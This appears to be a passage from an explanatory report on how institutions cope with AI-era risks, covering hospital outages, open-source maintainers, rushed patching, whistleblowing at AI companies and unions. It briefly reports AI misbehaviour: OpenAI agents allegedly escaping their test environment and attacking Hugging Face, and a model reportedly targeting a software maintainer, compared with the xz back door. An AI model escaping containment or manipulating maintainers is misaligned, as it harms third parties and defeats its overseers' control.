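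Finally, she reports near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. If the agent tries to open the customer records and the account blocks it, no customer is harmed. But the same agent may be running in 200 other towns with fewer restrictions, so she tells the supplier and the organisation through which water utilities share security warnings. A water operator who expects to lose her job over a near miss won't report it, and aviation has a good model for dealing with this problem. Since 1976 NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential scheme for pilots and others to report mistakes, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties.

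### What hospitals learn when their computers fail

Hospitals provide most of the evidence on whether fallbacks work, because their computers fail fairly often. For a 2014 paper, Dean Sittig and colleagues surveyed 50 American healthcare organisations, most of them large. Almost all had unexpectedly lost access to their electronic records at least once in the previous three years, and 70% had lost it for more than eight hours. Three reported that an outage had injured patients.

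Most hospitals have paper procedures for when electronic records are down, but staff don't always use them. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 about incidents that occurred during such outages. Almost half concerned laboratory orders and results. In 46% of the 76 reports, the hospital had no fallback procedure or staff did not follow it. Staff carried it out successfully in only 28%. A year later, the same team studied two hospitals and found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average when the records were down. Employees often blamed the delays on colleagues who made mistakes in the paper procedure or left forms incomplete.

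Practice should reduce mistakes like these, but the evidence is indirect. People write safety reports when something goes wrong, so the 76 reports exaggerate how often fallbacks fail, and neither study compared hospitals that rehearse with hospitals that don't. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that participants tended to gain knowledge and confidence, but there was little evidence on whether they then did better in a real emergency.

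Failures in real attacks suggest that rehearsal would help. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the UK, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it locally. At first it was unclear who should lead the response, and some staff had to communicate by WhatsApp. The trusts had also not installed a patch that would have protected them, although the health service's technology body had told them to do so in March and April.

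The stakes are high enough to justify practising even though the evidence is imperfect. In 2023 Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that about three in 100 hospital patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, normally die there, compared with about four in 100 of those already in hospital when a ransomware attack began. The attacked hospitals may have differed from others in other ways, although the researchers compared each hospital with itself over time to reduce that problem.

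A hospital's continuity plan has to include nearby hospitals. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments near a San Diego hospital group that was hit by ransomware in 2021. The two departments were not attacked, but their staff responded to 103 suspected strokes during the four weeks of the attack, up from 59 in the four weeks before it. Rehearsals that involve sending ambulances elsewhere therefore need to include the hospitals that would receive them.

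### The people who maintain shared software

A hospital or waterworks can install a patch only if somebody has written it, and that person is often a volunteer. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change for free. Its maintainers repair flaws and decide which changes to accept. According to Actu Alt Plus' *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026), 98% of commercial programs contain open-source code, but in 64% of the most widely used projects, four or fewer developers make 80% of the changes. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60% of maintainers were unpaid, and 61% of those unpaid maintainers worked alone (Socket, 2024).

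The best record of how AI has affected software maintainers' workload comes from curl, a program for transferring data with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the work almost every week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reported that a security team of seven received three or four reports of possible flaws a week. Many reports written with AI in that period were rubbish. A slide in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the faulty function, the crash and the supporting data were all invented. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

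By April, curl had stopped getting worthless security reports and was getting more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). This made the problem worse, because the team can dismiss nonsense quickly but needs hours or days to work out whether a well-argued report describes a real danger. Repairing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so a faster way to write patches would relieve only a small part of the burden.

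Throughout July 2026, curl's maintainers looked at vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, as they had announced in daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). They rested, cleared some neglected work and heard of no emergency, according to daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). No new company bought a support contract to keep its access to them. Companies that depend on curl may have judged the risk small, or may not have noticed the change.

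Reports arrived faster than ever in October. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week* for October 24, counted about 10 new ones a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. In May the team had forecast 55 confirmed flaws for the whole of 2026. By mid-September it had already published 45, according to Stenberg's letter of September 18. It published 24 more with a single release in October, according to the letter of October 16, and on December 5 another 19 were waiting for the next release. If the team publishes all of them, the year's total will be 88.

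The curl team now discusses less serious flaws in public instead of in private, so that more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but describes the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded" and sees no way to avoid the added risk.

Other projects are under similar pressure. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that almost a third of the code changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, and their greatest worry was burnout. That estimate includes AI-generated code that may be good. Some maintainers are leaving. Posch (2025) reports in *Libxml2 Narrowly Avoids Becoming Unmaintained* that libxml2, a library many programs use to read structured documents, briefly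 lost its only maintainer in 2025. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, which encrypts connections, will stop maintaining it in April 2027.

When a maintainer repairs a flaw that AI found, attackers can no longer use it, so the surge in AI-found flaws should eventually make software safer. AI also brings in more contributors. Curl has accepted code from more people in 2026 than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks many of them use AI for help and confidence, though someone still has to review what they send.

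The people who find flaws could do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. By contrast, when curl joined an Anthropic scanning programme, it received 45 findings at once. By mid-November the curl team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities, and almost all the others were ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's letter of November 14. Companies that use the software could also pay for the work, as Quintin (2026) argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

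Overworked maintainers are a security risk, because a maintainer is often the last person to examine code before it reaches millions of machines. In the xz attack, discovered in March 2024, someone spent more than two years gaining a tired volunteer's trust and then hid a back door in a widely used compression tool. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. AI systems may now attempt something similar. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it was testing in July, had targeted a real software project and its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

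### Patching in a hurry

Installing patches quickly has become more important and more dangerous. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. But InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers an article in which Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn small public clues into a working attack, which leaves less time between disclosure and exploitation.

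More than 70% of websites use PHP, so the flaws of October 2026 tested this on a huge scale. OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), but an outside audit had already pointed to one of them in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the small security team could not agree on a repair, partly because every option risked breaking other software. A repair became the top priority in August, when researchers using AI tools showed how serious the problem was.

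The team planned a coordinated release, but a security firm mistakenly published a revealing video and rumours spread, so the patches came out on October 21, a day early. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, urged organisations to take unpatched systems offline. Companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites. Going offline temporarily to stay secure is sensible for a public information page but much harder for a hospital's booking system. Many systems will never get the patches. Of the 5.1 million internet addresses that analysts identified as running PHP, at least 758,000 had versions too old to receive them.

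A month later, the NSA had trouble with a patch of its own. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press describe a series of failures:

| Date in November 2026 | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
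| 13 | US air traffic, which stopped for more than four hours | A malfunction in the aviation authority's network |
| 16 | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Some Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 | An NSA network for classified messages | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to PHP patches |

The government and the companies say there is no evidence of a cyberattack or a connection between the failures, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own failure. The link between AI and the outages rests mainly on one case. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the PHP patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. If Clayton is right, AI contributed only indirectly, by helping to find the flaws that everyone then rushed to repair. The Microsoft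 and Apple failures still show that well-funded engineers can break a service while trying to improve it.

In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) finds the outages more alarming because nobody attacked the systems that failed. Hospitals can prepare by deciding in advance which machines to patch immediately and which patches to test first. They can patch a public web server within hours and accept a short failure. For the system that dispenses drugs, they should first test the patch on a copy and keep the real system off the internet until it is patched. They should also practise their paper procedures before large updates, since a faulty update, like an attack, can make records unavailable.

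### The year 2000 repairs

Engineers have had to repair much of the world's software within a few years once before. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Engineers listed their systems, decided which mattered most, corrected or replaced the code and tested it with the clock set forward. They also wrote fallback plans, and North American electricity companies held two large drills in 1999. The US Commerce Department estimated that the work cost the United States about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001.

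Regulation and law, as well as professional conscience, drove the work on the Year 2000 problem. American bank regulators examined banks' progress and expected them to finish testing their critical systems by June 30, 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to tell investors how prepared they were, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made power plants report on their readiness. In 1998 Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about the problem, which made it safer for engineers to warn each other.

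Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the danger was real. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that waiting and repairing whatever failed would have been cheaper for most systems. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which spent much less and had few serious problems, and to small businesses that did nothing and were fine. Defenders of the repairs, including the computer scientist Martyn Thomas, who had led some of them, answer that engineers corrected many errors that would have caused serious failures. Countries that spent little also benefited from repairs that international software suppliers had already made, and many depended less on old custom-built programs.

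Some failures support the defenders' case. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome before anyone noticed the error in May. Other failures were more like those of November 2026. For example, the Pentagon temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites, and officials later blamed the repair.

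It probably makes sense to fix some systems in advance and others only after they fail. A shop can wait for its till to fail and then reset it. A bank can't take that risk with its accounts, because every other bank might fail on the same night and need the same engineers. A small waterworks can apply the same test to each of its systems by asking what would happen if that system failed everywhere at once.

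Comparing AI with the year 2000 problem gives reason for optimism about what engineers can do, but less about whether they will get the chance. In the earlier case, everyone knew the date and the kind of error to look for, and no opponent was searching for errors that engineers had missed. AI keeps uncovering new flaws, with no final date. Banks in 1999 also had money and pressure from regulators, while many software maintainers and small utilities have neither.

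### Volunteer defenders for small utilities

Volunteers have begun to help utilities that can't afford specialists. In August 2024, organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON launched DEF CON Franklin, which sends security experts to small American water systems for free. They map networks, list equipment, replace factory passwords and turn on two-factor authentication. The chief operator in the invented town has to do much the same work alone.

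About 350 people volunteered in the first year, but by August 2025 they had worked with only five water systems in four states. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. The difficulty evidently lay in placing the volunteers. A utility has to trust strangers with details of its weak points, someone has to settle who is liable if a volunteer breaks a pump controller, and the staff must be able to keep up the work after the volunteer leaves.

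Volunteer groups have grown much faster when their members could work remotely. The CTI League formed in March 2020 to protect hospitals during the pandemic and had more than 1,400 members in 76 countries within about a month. Members passed on warnings and helped take down nearly 3,000 websites and other online tools that criminals were using. They didn't need access to hospital networks for this work, but because they were remote, they couldn't rehearse paper procedures with nurses.

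A legal requirement would have reached far more water systems. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, objecting to the cost for small systems and to the way the agency had imposed the rule. Two water industry associations joined them, and in October the agency withdrew the requirement. One of the associations, the National Rural Water Association, later became a partner in DEF CON Franklin.

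## Warning, refusing and resigning: engineers inside AI companies

An engineer at a frontier developer can help change an AI model or delay its release, while a waterworks operator can limit what an AI agent does in her own plant. Engineers at these companies may also notice a danger before anyone outside does. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from their test environment. If that is right, an engineer who spotted the signs could have objected internally, refused to continue the tests,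 told someone outside the company or resigned.

### Four ways to act

| Act | What it can change | What it may cost her | What protects her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally, for example to a manager or the security team | The flaw itself, within hours, if someone listens | Goodwill, perhaps a promotion | Company policy, and in some cases the law |
| Refusing a task, such as starting the next test | The timetable, if nobody else can or will do the task | Her job | Usually nothing, unless the task is illegal |
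| Disclosing to outsiders, such as a regulator, an independent evaluator or a journalist | How many people know, and who can put pressure on the company | Her job, a lawsuit, offers from other employers | The law, depending on whom she tells |
| Resigning | Little by itself, but more if she is hard to replace or explains her reasons | Her salary, any shares she has not yet earned, and her access to information | The company can no longer fire her, but her confidentiality agreement still binds her |

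Objecting internally is usually the best first step for an engineer, because her colleagues can fix a problem, such as a gap in the test environment, the same day. A written objection also makes a later disclosure more credible and helps her prove retaliation if the company punishes her. Skipping this step makes sense only if the harm is imminent or the people she would tell are hiding the problem.

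A refusal has the most effect when few people can do the work. An engineer can stop a test by refusing if she alone can certify the test environment, but if 40 colleagues can start the test, one of them probably will.

An engineer can resign without giving a reason, or blow the whistle and try to keep her job, though news reports often treat resigning and whistleblowing as the same thing. If a whistleblower resigns early, she can no longer check whether the company fixed the flaw she reported.

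### What the professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says that if leaders do not act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". It also tells members to examine the situation first, because careless reports can themselves do harm. Members may reveal confidential information only to appropriate authorities, and only if it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's own rules or the code.

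The code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), last revised in 2020, commits members to putting public safety first and promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public or the environment. It also forbids retaliation against people who report a violation.

Both codes would require the engineer to report the escaped agents to her managers. If they did nothing, the ACM's code would support her going to a public authority, but would give her little support for posting the details online. Neither code specifies how likely or how serious a danger must be before she goes outside the company. This is a large gap when experts disagree about the danger, as they do about loss of control.

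The codes are also weakly enforced. The ACM can expel a member, but an engineer can work at any AI company without belonging to it. By contrast, a doctor who endangers patients can lose the licence they legally need to practise. American states license engineers, but mainly those who offer services to the public, such as bridge designers, and many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. Examiners introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, when only 81 people had taken it. Employers rarely asked for the licence, and the ACM had opposed licensing since 1999, partly because the field had no settled body of knowledge to test.

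A licence can also protect the person who holds it. A doctor under pressure to do something dangerous can say that it would end her career, and the hospital can't replace her with someone unlicensed. Software engineers can't make this argument because they generally don't need a licence to work.

The codes may not have much influence on people's decisions either. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas from software work. Some read the ACM's code first, and their decisions did not differ measurably from the others'. Reading a code once is a weak test of what a profession could do with training and penalties, but most software engineers get no more than a single reading.

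### The law in December 2026

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that somebody broke the law. Such laws suit fraud better than AI, where a company may do something very dangerous that no law forbids. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly solves this problem. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if no law was broken. It also protects them for reporting violations of SB 53 itself.

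The definition of a catastrophic risk is narrow. A model must be likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

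The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send her monthly updates on their investigation. If the company punishes her and she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

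SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law or regulation. That law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in something illegal, but not one who refuses a task that is reckless but legal.

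The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it makes the employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. It can also protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, if reporting to them would be futile or risky, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. But the report must concern a suspected breach of EU law, and the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The directive also probably doesn't protect an engineer in San Francisco.

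The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cancel any contract term that takes these rights away. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

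| What the engineer does | Does SB 53 protect her? | Do EU rules protect her? | Would the US bill protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a safety tester, she tells an authority that a model could help someone kill thousands of people, though no law has been broken | Yes | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Yes |
| She gives the same warning, but her job is to train models | No | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Yes |
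| As a safety tester, she reports that a chatbot makes some users' delusions worse, though no law has been broken | Probably not, because the harm is not catastrophic as the law defines it | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Probably |
| As a safety tester, she gives her evidence to a journalist | No | In limited circumstances | No |

The escaped agents are a harder case. If they were quietly using a stranger's server, the engineer might struggle to argue that she foresaw 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so SB 53 might not help her. The older Californian law might protect her better, because breaking into a computer is a crime, but it is unclear how that applies when nobody told the software to do it. She would have to make her decision about speaking out before any court had settled the question, and most people in her position would want to consult a lawyer first.

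### Project Maven and the right to warn

The best-known collective refusal by AI engineers was at Google. In 2017 the company agreed to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

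The protest's influence on the decision is unusually clear in this case, because the executive responsible told employees that the backlash was damaging the company. But the protest had less effect on Project Maven than on Google, as the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. It had also become less tolerant of protest by then, having fired dozens of workers in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with Israel.

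In May 2024, press reports revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign, although he believed refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's shares, so he kept his.

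The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because many of the risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 and the federal bill both address this by covering some dangers even when no law has been broken. The letter may have influenced them, but California's legislators were already debating protection for AI whistleblowers when it came out.

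### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's leaders responded with public reassurances, and the story drew attention mostly within the industry.

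A similar act had a far greater effect in September 2026. Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised, so his warning went against his own financial interest.

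Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must "cut corners". In *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026), the software engineer Antonin compares him to the Facebook employee who in 2021 exposed the company's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls. The comparison is only partly right, because outsiders could read and judge Facebook's slides, whereas Coxon released no documents. His evidence was his own judgement and his account of his colleagues' beliefs.

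One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that this support from people still at the company distinguishes the resignation from earlier ones. The support made the warning harder to dismiss as a former employee's complaint, although colleagues who share the same assumptions may also make the same mistakes.

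The post's timing also mattered. According to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), researchers had issued such warnings for years with little effect, but the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen. If so, the same post might have gone almost unnoticed a year earlier, and another engineer cannot count on repeating its success.

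The resignation had some direct consequences. Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply to Coxon. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Coxon's post led him to explain his reasons sooner than he had planned. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on October 5 about a set of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

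The larger effects are much less certain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, report that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, but that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also contributed. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. Their support does not make the bill law, however, and the attack on Hugging Face had given senators a separate reason to back it. No one can show that Coxon caused Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model, and the company's chief executive said no incident had prompted it.

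### Three dismissals at OpenAI

About three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups on October 8, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired agree on very little. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not say what information was involved.

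Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

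Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has good reason to keep some safety information from attackers and competitors. But a rule broad enough to cover every useful conversation with an evaluator would also let a company remove people it finds inconvenient.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, with the sensitive parts removed.

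The law may not help the three researchers even if their account is correct. SB 53 probably covers them, since they are safety staff. But it does not protect them for telling METR about a danger, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. A company can therefore invite an evaluator in and still dismiss an employee for what she tells the evaluator. Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to any evaluator the company has engaged.

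The three researchers also worry that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. That would be a serious harm, but it is hard to measure because there is no record of an employee's decision to keep quiet. California's lawsuit came about a month after the dismissals, but it concerns the July attack, and the timing is not evidence that the dismissals led to it.

### Whether to stay or leave

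On October 8, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. Bengio is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and he addressed his essay to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. The argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier developers are taking an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.
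2. Safety work inside the companies does too little to reduce that risk.
3. People who stay help the companies continue.
4. They could do more good elsewhere.
5. If they put safety first, they should therefore leave.

Many people who stay accept the first premise, and the disagreement is mostly about the others. Hubinger thinks extinction is a real possibility and that nobody yet has a plan to prevent it, but he still works at Anthropic.

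Bengio writes that safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. That is probably true, but safety work can reduce risk without slowing the race. An engineer who closes a gap in a test environment may prevent an attack even if the next model comes out on schedule. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, argued in January 2025 that about ten committed people inside a careless company could still put in place useful protections that require few resources.

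Whether the third premise holds depends on the job. Someone in pretraining directly makes models more capable, while someone who looks for dangerous behaviour mostly doesn't. Her work may still help the company win customers and reassure regulators, and if managers ignore her findings, that reassurance may be her main contribution.

As for the fourth, Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, as an alternative, so he is recruiting as well as advising. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Benton chose METR instead, because he thinks there will be no political will to restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see what happens inside them. But an evaluator like METR needs people in the company who answer its questions candidly, as Korbak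 says he was doing, and there would be fewer of them if every safety-minded engineer left.

The most common reason for staying is that someone worse would take the job. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped by a version of this argument about their companies. If the companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Individual engineers reason in the same way about their own jobs.

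Suppose an engineer decides whether test environments are safe enough to use. She rejects ten out of 100 in a year, and her replacement would reject four. If the company always follows the reviewer's decisions, six more unsafe tests will go ahead each year if she leaves. That is a strong reason to stay, unless she could do something unusually valuable outside, such as an investigation that leads several companies to redesign their test environments.

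If managers overrule four out of five rejections, she stops only two tests a year, and her replacement would stop about one. She may be risking her integrity and lending the company her good name to stop one extra test a year. The replacement argument therefore depends heavily on whether anyone acts on what she says, which she can check by counting how often her objections have changed a decision.

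If another capable person can do the pretraining work of a researcher like Coxon, his resignation has little effect on how fast the company moves or how dangerous its work is. The value of resigning then lies almost entirely in what he says afterwards.

The replacement argument also holds only if people leave one at a time. A company may easily replace any one of 50 engineers, but it would have to delay its work if all 50 left in a month. Thousands of signatures on the letter about Project Maven led Google to end a contract, which one signature would not have done. Labour law can also give some protection to engineers who act together, especially through a union.

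The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned this way of reasoning in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire a more enthusiastic man. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh. An engineer can reasonably refuse to help build some systems, even if someone else will build them instead. But a refusal on those grounds protects her integrity rather than the public, who would still face the system her replacement built.

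An engineer can also easily believe the replacement argument for the wrong reasons, since believing it lets her keep a well-paid and interesting job. Bengio admits he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An engineer who stays could guard against this by writing down now what would make her leave, such as a release over the safety team's written objection, and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

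## Unions, professional bodies, charities and community groups

An engineer or nurse who objects to an AI system on her own is easy to overrule. Members of an organisation have bargaining power if they can stop work together. A professional body can set one standard for everybody, so that careful practitioners don't lose work to careless ones. Subscriptions and donations pay for lawyers, researchers and phone lines. A group can also support someone with legal standing, the right to bring a case, through years of litigation. And a union can protect a member who speaks up, because most American union contracts require an employer to show just cause before firing anyone, while most other American employees can be fired for almost any reason.

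### The screenwriters' agreement of 2023

Screenwriters won the best-known AI terms. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly because its members feared that studios would have software draft scripts and pay writers less to polish them. According to the summary by the WGA, the resulting agreement had four AI terms:

- Text written by AI cannot reduce a writer's credit or rights.
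- A company may not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI.
- The union may still argue that its contract or other law forbids companies to train AI on members' scripts.

The last term only postponed a dispute. The others protect writers' work and pay, and do little for anyone else's safety. But they showed that a group with no technical expertise could win a right to refuse AI and a duty to disclose it without waiting for a law. By the time the agreement expired in May 2026, members had approved a four-year successor with 90% in favour, after a negotiation that AP (2026) called surprisingly smooth.

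### Nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Hospital staff are more closely connected to public safety, since an AI tool's mistake may reach a patient through them. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff at Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer and hospital operator. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the Alliance and Kaiser Permanente spent more than 150 hours on AI in 2025. Kochan had presented ideas for involving workers to both sides beforehand, so he is partly assessing the use of his own advice.

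The unions and managers disagreed mainly about timing. The unions wanted a say from the moment someone defines the problem a tool should solve. Managers replied that early decisions are often confidential and that many parts of Kaiser make them. Managers also resisted letting union representatives join existing technology committees.

The compromise was a national task force, with five members from each side, that discusses AI projects affecting several regions and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers will also look for problems that AI could help solve. *AI and Technology* (2025), the text by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, promises timely news about technology that changes people's jobs and states that AI should complement clinical judgement. However, Kochan and colleagues found no clear, enforceable guardrails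 in this statement of values. The task force could advise Kaiser to drop a dangerous tool but could not force it to.

These terms survived a pay dispute that included a five-day strike in October 2025 and a four-week strike by some nurses and clinicians early in 2026. Kaiser ended national bargaining in February, and the AI terms became part of the local contracts in March. The task force therefore depends on a partnership that both sides are still trying to repair. There is no evidence yet on whether the task force makes patients safer, but it may make AI easier to introduce. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reports that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it.

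### When a contract has consequences

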